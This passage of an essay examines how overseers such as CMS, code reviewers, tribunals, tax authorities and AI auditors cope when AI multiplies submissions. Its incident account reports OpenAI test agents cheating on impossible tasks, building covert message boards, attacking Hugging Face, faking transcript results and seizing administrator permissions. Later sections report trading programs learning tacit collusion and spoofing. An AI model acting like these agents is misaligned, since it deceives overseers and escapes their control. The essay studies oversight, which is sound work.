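The main dispute is about extrapolation, applying the error rate in a sample to all of an insurer's members. Suppose CMS samples 200 of a plan's 100,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $600. The insurer repays $120,000 without extrapolation and $60 million with it.

Extrapolation also changes what an insurer can expect to lose on each unsupported diagnosis. If an insurer reports one worth $3,600, there is a 0.2% chance that the member is in the sample, so the expected repayment is $7.20. Using AI to read ten times as many records would let CMS raise that to $72, while extrapolating from the current sample would raise it to about $3,600.

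CMS (2023) adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation from payment year 2018 onwards but not for 2011 to 2017. A federal court in Texas threw out the rule on procedural grounds in September 2025. CMS proposed much the same rule again in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so any 2018 findings CMS issues by the end of 2026 will come before the new rule is final.

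CMS estimates that the changes could bring in about $9 billion for each payment year, but it has not recovered any of this money yet, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is about half of the $17 billion estimate. Legal 500 expects further disputes and delay, partly because CMS again refuses to apply a "fee-for-service adjuster", which would reduce insurers' repayments to allow for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. The argument for the adjuster is that if those records also contain unsupported diagnoses, the payment rates already reflect them, so requiring insurers' records to be perfect would underpay insurers.

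Other parts of the government can act in the meantime. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that the health department's inspector general found almost $180 million in overpayments at just two plans over two years. In 2025 the Justice Department was suing large insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Anthem, under the False Claims Act, according to Mintz's *Medicare Advantage Under The Microscope*. That law allows triple damages, so it can deter an insurer that would otherwise risk only having to repay the money. But each lawsuit takes lawyers years of work, and AI can do only part of it.

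### A company that doubled its output

CMS can decide how many records to sample, but reviewers who are supposed to look at everything have a harder time when AI multiplies the work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The reviewers were the developers' colleagues rather than outside overseers, but they faced a similar shortage of time.

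The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's progress with that of coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46.

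The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle as before.

| Share of changes with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to handle, it now handles 310. People review 211 of these, up from 89. The number with no human review has risen ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, as Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicts for reviewers under pressure.

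### What flat merge and revert rates show

The usual measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse.

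The merge rate says little about the quality of review, because merging is the reviewers' own decision. If they approved everything, it would be 100%. The revert rate is better evidence, but it counts only the defects that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. Suppose 5% of changes contain a serious defect both before and after the company adopts AI:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
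| Changes a month | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Defective changes | 50 | 155 |
| Stopped in review | 30 | 31 |
| Merged, then noticed and reverted | 10 | 31 |
| Merged and never noticed | 10 | 93 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

In this invented case, hidden defects increase ninefold, but the revert rate stays at 1% because fewer people have read the code and noticed that something is wrong with it. The flat rates are also consistent with a much better outcome, in which the AI reviewers catch everything that people used to catch. He and colleagues did not measure how accurate the AI reviewers were. The company could test this by planting known defects and counting how many get through, or by having experienced engineers re-examine a random sample of merged changes.

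Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The median gap between these and AI-written changes was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

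*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes made by a person with AI in open-source projects are closed without explicit review. Contributors who don't own the code get faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, although they presumably know the code less well. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. More AI-written code therefore does not always lead to hasty approval, but reviewers need time to read it.

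### When the public files more

A software company can decide that some changes need no human reader, but a tribunal often can't do the same with appeals, because each person who files one may have a legal right to a decision.

Suppose a benefits tribunal receives 10,000 appeals a year and has just enough staff to decide them at five hours each. Chatbots make it easier to write an appeal, and the number rises to 15,000 a year. After two years the tribunal has a backlog of 10,000 appeals, or a full year's work. To keep up without more staff, it would have to cut the time per appeal by a third. AI might save that much time by summarising files and finding earlier decisions, unless the new appeals are longer and raise more points.

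Many of the extra 5,000 appeals may be justified. Michigan and Australia took money from people who had done nothing wrong but never replied to a confusing letter, which a chatbot could have helped them answer. A fee or a longer form would reduce the number of appeals but might put off the same people. The tribunal also loses a useful clue about how seriously someone takes a complaint, because a detailed, well-argued letter used to take effort and now anyone can produce one in a minute.

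A rise in appeals doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, because the agency may have made more mistakes and staff often can't tell who or what drafted a letter. A tribunal could learn more from the share of appeals that succeed. If appeals increase by half and the success rate holds steady, chatbots are probably helping people with good cases at least as much as people with bad ones.

Governments can also cause a flood of submissions. CMS has proposed requiring insurers to report suspected fraud from 2028, and Legal 500 expects this to bring more referrals. If CMS penalises insurers for missing a case but not for reporting a weak one, an insurer's safest policy is to have software refer everything that looks slightly odd. CMS would then receive more information but have less time to read each report.

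### When do equal tools leave the overseer no better off?

Suppose CMS and an insurer use the same program to judge whether a record supports a diagnosis. The insurer holds 1,000 unsupported diagnoses, and the program can recognise 600 of them. Before reporting anything, the insurer runs the program, drops 300 of the 600, and finds more convincing passages in the records for the other 300. When CMS later runs the program, all 700 remaining diagnoses pass.

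The audit's yield is now zero, although 700 unsupported diagnoses remain. The program has still done some good, because the insurer would have reported the other 300 if it had not expected an audit. Yield alone can't show whether insurers have become more honest or better at passing audits.

The insurer has the advantage here because it can test its paperwork as often as it likes, while CMS sees only the final version. CMS could keep its program secret, as tax authorities do with their audit rules. It could also benefit from its own delay by checking old records with newer tools, since an insurer that reported diagnoses in 2018 could not test them against software from 2026. To use this advantage, CMS needs the tools and the legal power to recover the money.

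The insurer also has a stronger financial incentive. It can justify spending up to $3,600 to find a diagnosis that brings in $3,600 a year, but a government auditor who recovers that amount does not get a bigger budget. Years ago CMS considered using recovery audit contractors, who keep a share of what they recover, but GAO found that CMS had no specific plan or timetable for it. Such contractors would have a reason to buy good software, but also to reject sound diagnoses, which would lead to more appeals.

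The government can instead make extra diagnoses less valuable. Healthcare Dive describes a new payment formula, V28, that is meant to reduce the gains from inflated coding. Its three-year phase-in ends in 2026. If a formula halved the payment for the heart condition to $1,800, it would halve the profit on every false report without CMS having to review any files. But it would also halve the payment for patients who really have the condition, so insurers might try to avoid them.

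### Is it cheaper to produce a record or to check it?

The effect depends on what the check has to establish. Software can now produce a plausible document with almost no effort, but some documents are just as easy to verify.

| Submission | How software helps produce it | What a proper check needs | Cheaper side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with a page reference | Searches hundreds of pages | A coder reads one page | Checking |
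| Doubtful diagnosis from a home visit | Drafts a complete note | A doctor examines the patient | Producing |
| Complaint with ten allegations | Drafts the letter | Staff question both parties | Producing |
| Forged bank statement | Creates the image | The bank confirms the balance | Checking, with access to the bank's data |

CMS already makes insurers find the evidence for the diagnoses it audits. Crowell & Moring reports that CMS accepts at most two medical records for each category of diagnosis, because one valid record is enough. The insurer may need software to find the best two in a long file, but the coder who checks them reads only those two. Without the limit, an insurer could send every record it has and leave the coder to search them.

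That works for checking whether a record exists, but not whether it is true. If a nurse notes a heart condition during a home visit, the coder can confirm what the note says, but only a medical examination would show whether the patient has it. Mintz reports that the health department's inspector general remains sceptical of diagnoses from home visits. AI that helps write the notes could make them more complete, and so more likely to pass an audit, without making the diagnoses more accurate.

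An overseer that can't afford to check every submission can still deter false ones by punishing those it finds. Suppose a false claim costs $1 to produce and pays $3,000, and a proper check costs $300. Checking 10,000 claims would cost $3 million. If the overseer instead checks a random fifth, for $600,000, and fines each offender $15,000, a false claim has an expected gain of $2,400 and an expected fine of $3,000, so filing one loses money on average. This works against an insurer with a known address and enough money to pay the fine, but not against someone who files under an invented name and disappears.

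Access to data can shift the advantage from the forger to the auditor. An examiner who has only an image of a bank statement must look for flaws, which gets harder as forgeries improve. If the agency can ask the bank directly, it only has to compare two numbers, and the quality of the forgery doesn't matter. Australia's welfare agency gained a similar advantage when it began to receive pay reports from employers. This works only if someone other than the claimant holds an honest record and the agency has the right to see it.

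## What are overseers allowed to see?

An experiment in Denmark shows how much it can matter whether an overseer can check a claim against someone else's records. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

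Taxpayers hid almost none of the income that someone else also reported, such as wages that an employer declares. An earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that no one else reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income. On these figures, taxpayers hid about 2% of their income overall, and nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income was in the 5% that no one else reported.

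The gap between 0.3% and 37% doesn't prove that outside reports alone keep people honest, because the experiment randomised audits but not third-party reporting, and people who run a business may differ from employees in other ways. But the randomised results point in the same direction. Kleven and colleagues found that people reported substantially more of their own income after an audit, and that letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of one. Taxpayers evidently respond to the risk of detection, and detection is close to certain when an employer has already reported the same wage. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes low evasion in advanced economies more to third-party reports than to moral reluctance to cheat.

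The Brazilian state of São Paulo rewarded shoppers for making sure that shops reported their sales, which created outside reports where few had existed. A shopper gave a tax number at the till, could check online whether the shop had sent the receipt to the tax authority, and could complain if it hadn't. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Joana Naritomi, 2019) found that firms' reported sales rose by at least 21% over four years.

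Neither result depended on cleverer analysis of tax returns. But access helps less when the dispute is about what the records mean. Two Indian surveillance teams had Jane Street's trades and saw no proof of manipulation. The IRS found hundreds of unexplained partnership balance sheets but audited none.

Records from an AI-run operation's banks, suppliers and customers can also confirm what it paid, bought and sold. But an overseer needs access to the operation itself to learn why its software made a decision, or what the software tried and failed to do.

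### Four levels of access

Suppose an insurer lets AI decide its claims, and an update in May makes the system refuse valid claims from patients whose files lack a postcode. The table shows what a regulator could learn with different kinds of access. All the figures are invented.

| Access | What the regulator receives | What it can learn | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statements | A report that AI decides 98% of claims within a day | The insurer relies heavily on AI | Whether the decisions are right |
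| Records on request | 500 claim files from June | Some refusals look wrong | Whether other files are similar |
| Continuous data feed | Every decision, each day | Refusals rose from 6% to 9% in the week of the update | Why they rose |
| Direct inspection | Both versions of the system, and interviews with its engineers | The new version refuses a claim it would accept with a postcode | Faults that inspectors don't think to test for |

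The feed would let the regulator notice the problem within days, but only an inspection would reveal the cause. If the regulator had 500 files and no feed, it might find the bad refusals and attribute them to ordinary error.

AI developers already offer outsiders several of these kinds of access. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a safety test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding.

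Overseers can fill some of these gaps by requesting records. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the company's report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of the company's internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). Such reviews can also change what the public reads. After METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version in line with the review (METR, 2026). But a reviewer who relies on requested records has to know what to ask for, and depends on the company to answer fully.

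A one-off review also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that its findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They propose that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions expire automatically when those conditions change. Between full audits, software would monitor the parts that change fastest.

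Direct inspection can find problems that a company has missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A request for documents would probably not have revealed them, because a company can't have documents describing a weakness it doesn't know about.

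Inspectors also need enough time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, access to information and time as separate needs, and find that evaluators often get little of each. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. A developer could therefore offer a full copy of a model for two days, or a restricted version for two months, and argue that either was appropriate.

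### Can bank supervisors test the models that threaten banks?

An overseer may need to use a model as well as read about it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos to selected users but not to the public. Cybersecurity experts thought it posed significant challenges to banks, many of which run on old software. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that regulators around the world talked with banks about how well prepared their systems were, but it does not report that any financial authority could use or test Mythos.

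Suppose a bank tells its supervisor that it has found and repaired 40 weaknesses in its payment system. If the supervisor had the same AI model as a potential attacker, it could run the model against a copy of the system to look for weaknesses the bank missed. Without the model, the supervisor has to rely on the bank's account, and the bank may not have had access to the model either.

Even an overseer with access to a model might get a version that refuses the relevant work. METR had this problem in August 2026, when it used an OpenAI model to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Filters against hacking hindered the analysis until OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls this unfiltered access crucial to the work.

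Supervisors could learn something about many firms at once by testing a few widely used models. Global News reports that 76% of the financial firms and AI vendors in the Cambridge survey rely on OpenAI, while just over half of all respondents used Google's models and just over a third used Anthropic's. But only 24% of the authorities collect data on firms' use of AI, so most would struggle to identify which firms a newly discovered fault in a model affects.

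Regulators generally hold a bank responsible for harm its AI causes, even if a supplier built the AI. The Cambridge report, as Global News quotes it, says this principle gets harder to apply when an outside vendor provides and manages an autonomous system. The bank may be unable to inspect the vendor's model, in which case the supervisor can't learn much about the model by inspecting the bank.

The better-documented change in 2026 was in what AI developers showed specialist evaluators. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. Such tests measure a model's general capabilities, so a bank supervisor would still have to find out how well a particular bank's software would withstand the model.

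### How much confidence does an audit deserve?

Two audits may reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this difference. At the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for all developers of the most capable models.

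At the second level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the two highest levels, auditors would take still less for granted, and at the fourth they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

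For example, a company might claim that only 50 employees can copy its most powerful model. A first-level auditor might read the security policy and check one system's settings. A second-level auditor might compare the list of 50 with the access logs and interview some of the people on the list. A fourth-level auditor would also have to establish that the logs are complete and that no other copy exists. This top level is so difficult because the auditor has to rule out that the company has hidden evidence, as well as assess the evidence it has shown.

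*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes extending audits to models that only a company's own staff use. This matters for AI-run operations because a developer may use its most capable systems internally long before it sells them. Auditors would see the models' internals and how the company trains them, allocates computing power and makes safety decisions.

Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they might gain from more demand for audits. The paper also proposes a body to supervise auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, so its proposals would limit the auditors' freedom as well as the companies'.

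### Investigating OpenAI's agents

The fullest public account of outsiders investigating an AI-run operation concerns an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, the attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

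Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

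The investigators corrected at least one mistake after they got wider access. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, with nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, they learned that it was a name for an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. METR writes that each return visit substantially deepened its understanding.

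The investigators also tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many of the transcripts had gaps, they had records of only a little over 90% of it. They could estimate what was missing only because OpenAI had shared both the messages and the transcripts.

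The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, and a token is about three-quarters of a word, one person would need about 72 years of full-time reading to finish them. The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sort the material and pick out passages for them to read. They used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to do this.

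The software produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One AI agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, but says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. OpenAI gave the investigators both access to the records and the tools to read them, without which the access would have been of little use.

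### What the investigators could not establish

The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Redwood Research (2026) notes that these events were out of scope, as was any question not about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. The investigators therefore did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's repairs would prevent another one.

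They also could not establish how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't test it in new situations. In July METR had proposed letting investigators of such incidents run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder reported. By then METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

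They also could not be sure that the records were intact. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show a false result for a command, and METR found examples in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples it found were small, obvious tests. By 19 July agents had also obtained administrator permissions on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

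Outside records are more useful when the software under investigation can change its own records. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts show the same date. The agents could have altered a log at OpenAI without changing Hugging Face's records, much as a Danish taxpayer can misreport a wage but can't change the employer's report. This check works only for actions that reach another organisation, so an agent that hides its mistakes from its own company may leave no outside record.

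OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. METR had not seen the OpenAI report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator could watch a model's development and talk to staff over a longer period instead of arriving after an incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the scheme is voluntary and leaves companies considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish. That month the leading developers also signed a White House accord committing them to independent external auditors.

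On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

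Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier would get more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

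These terms followed a dispute. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. METR had asked for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access.

An earlier METR project shows how much difference a company's internal data can make. From mid-August to late October, METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to study how quickly the company was improving its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving them about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

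The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that someone who looked only at public models could make a case that the underlying pace had not changed, but that adding the unreleased models rules this out. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, researchers with the same skills changed their minds because they saw more data, which is good evidence that access matters. But he says the result did not surprise him, because he had largely inferred it from what the companies had already disclosed. An outsider can sometimes reach the right answer without access, but will have less evidence to convince anyone who disagrees.

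The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. His summary gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the estimate is very uncertain even though METR saw the redacted evidence.

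All this access depends on the companies' consent. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission firmer powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can require documents and information, evaluate a model itself if those are not enough, and fine a developer that doesn't comply. It can use these powers to overcome a refusal, but it has to know which documents exist before it can ask for the right ones. METR's employees, who sit beside the people who write those documents, are more likely to learn that they exist.

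### The case against wider access

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some records. People tell chatbots about their health, finances and families, and have not agreed to let outside evaluators read the conversations. Evaluators can answer many questions without knowing who wrote the conversations, just as surveillance of US share trading can continue now that the audit trail no longer holds customers' names. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model gave dangerous medical advice needs to see the advice. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The evaluator would then depend on the summary, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation show that this can be risky.

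Companies also worry about trade secrets. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that was preparing to go public, and readers can't judge it without the redacted material.

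One answer is to separate who may see the evidence from who may read the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends showing the most sensitive information to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary. A second evaluator with the same access could check the first one's conclusions without publishing any secrets. Adding a second evaluator would cost more but would help with the weakness McCandlish concedes.

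Giving more outsiders access also gives attackers more ways to get in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic's arrangement reduces this risk by giving evaluators company computers, so less data has to leave Anthropic's systems. But the arrangement could also let the company see which files the evaluators open, which might discourage an employee from pointing them to something embarrassing.

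Evaluators who work closely with a company may also become reluctant to criticise it. METR writes that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that during the Hugging Face investigation it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free computing credits, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A company could still end an investigation by withdrawing its cooperation, even if METR's funding were unaffected.

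Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, raises a more direct conflict. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company they evaluate, but it pays Accenture for its evaluation work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

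Anthropic compares its scheme to placing permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Rotation also makes it harder for examiners to grow too close to the bank. Unlike a bank, which must admit examiners it didn't choose, Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it.

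## Can an overseer's AI recognise misconduct devised by another AI?

An overseer with complete records can still miss misconduct that its software has no rule for. In simulated markets, trading programs have learned to compete less aggressively without being told to, and none of their orders looks wrong. An overseer that noticed this might still be unable to punish it, because many laws against manipulation and price-fixing depend on what people intended or agreed. Experiments with language models suggest that a weaker AI often fails to catch a stronger one, though these experiments leave out much of what an auditor can use.

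### How trading programs learn to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two programs trade an asset over many rounds. In each round, both programs are told the asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. A market maker sees only the total orders and sets the price. Some of the other traders buy and sell at random, while others respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value.

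Suppose an asset that is usually worth $100 is worth $112 in this round, and its price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the programs buy. These figures are invented, but they follow the model's formulas.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

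If both programs buy 4,000 shares, neither can gain by changing its own order, so this is the competitive result. Both would earn more by buying 3,000, as a cartel would, but then either could gain at the other's expense by buying more. People in a cartel deal with this temptation by making an agreement and threatening anyone who breaks it, but the programs had no way to communicate.

Each program used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, where the situation consists of the last price, the asset's last true value and its current one. After each round, the program updates one estimate:

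new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Dou and colleagues set α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01 and ρ, the weight on future profit, at 0.95. At first the program chooses orders at random, then it increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate.

In a market with little random trading, the price shows roughly how much the two programs bought. Large orders do well early on, while the other program is still choosing at random. Once both programs mostly place large orders, profits from those orders fall, and so do the programs' estimates of them. Occasional experiments then show that small orders earn more after a round in which the price moved only moderately. Both programs start placing small orders, which again move the price only moderately, so they keep placing them. After a large price move, however, large orders still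 have the highest estimates. If one program buys too much, both place large orders in the next round and lose money. This acts as a punishment, although neither program has any information about the other trader.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing one program to place a larger order for a single round. That program made more money in that round, but in the next round both programs traded heavily and lost money. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' data, the extra profit fell to zero.

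A different process produces the same restraint when there is a lot of random trading. Suppose a program places a large order just as random traders also buy heavily. The price jumps and the program loses money, so it lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders. It then rarely tries one again, so it never collects the evidence that the loss was bad luck. The effect of a lucky gain doesn't last, because the program repeats the order until its estimate comes back down. Both programs end up trading too cautiously, which benefits them both.

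In 1,000 simulated sessions with little random trading, the programs' average profit was about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. That is only about 10% above the competitive profit, because even a perfect cartel of two gains little in this market. In the example, each program would earn $17,500 instead of $16,000. The extra profit came from the investors who ignored news. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less accurately.

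### What surveillance software would see

Surveillance data would show ordinary purchases at the market price and no messages between the firms, whereas spoofing leaves cancelled orders. A program that buys 3,000 shares when it could profitably buy 4,000 looks like one with a smaller budget or less certain information. To tell the difference, the overseer would need to know what information the program had about the asset and how far a larger order would have moved the price.

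The punishment does leave a pattern over time. Dou and colleagues added unexpected orders of different sizes to the market. The programs did not react to an order 0.25% the size of their usual one, but reacted about equally strongly to orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%. Software could search for pairs of traders that suddenly trade heavily after a price move passes some threshold. But many lawful strategies also react to large price moves, so the search would produce false positives. In the market with more random trading, there is no such reaction to detect.

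An overseer with access to the programs could do much better by copying them into a simulator and repeating the researchers' experiments. It could force one program to buy more and see whether the other responds, or check whether either could have earned more by trading more. The overseer needs the programs themselves because even a complete record of their orders would not show what they would have done in other circumstances.

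Overseers have an easier task when an AI rediscovers an old trick. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader that had profit as its only goal and discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites an algorithm that found a pump-and-dump scheme, in which a trader drives up a price and then sells to others who follow the trend. Some simulated manipulators also adapt to particular detectors, though *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that adapting made spoofing less effective.

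Software that catches a known trick may also flag many honest traders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained detector on 2,400 simulated sessions of manipulative trading. The detector flagged all of them, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker. Where manipulation is rare, nearly all its alerts about such firms would be false positives.

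Nandi and colleagues also gave lawful trading tasks to two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The only alerts came from accidental trades in which an agent bought from itself. Sonnet made such trades in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, or 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. An automatic check that rejected these orders removed every alert, but the full set of checks cut Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Nandi and colleagues warn that a lack of alerts does not prove that an agent complies with the rules.

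When the researchers asked Sonnet to design manipulative trades, it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one wording, and Sonnet might have complied with another. Refusals also can't prevent the kind of collusion Dou and colleagues found, because nobody asked those programs to do anything wrong.

### Are the simulated markets too simple?

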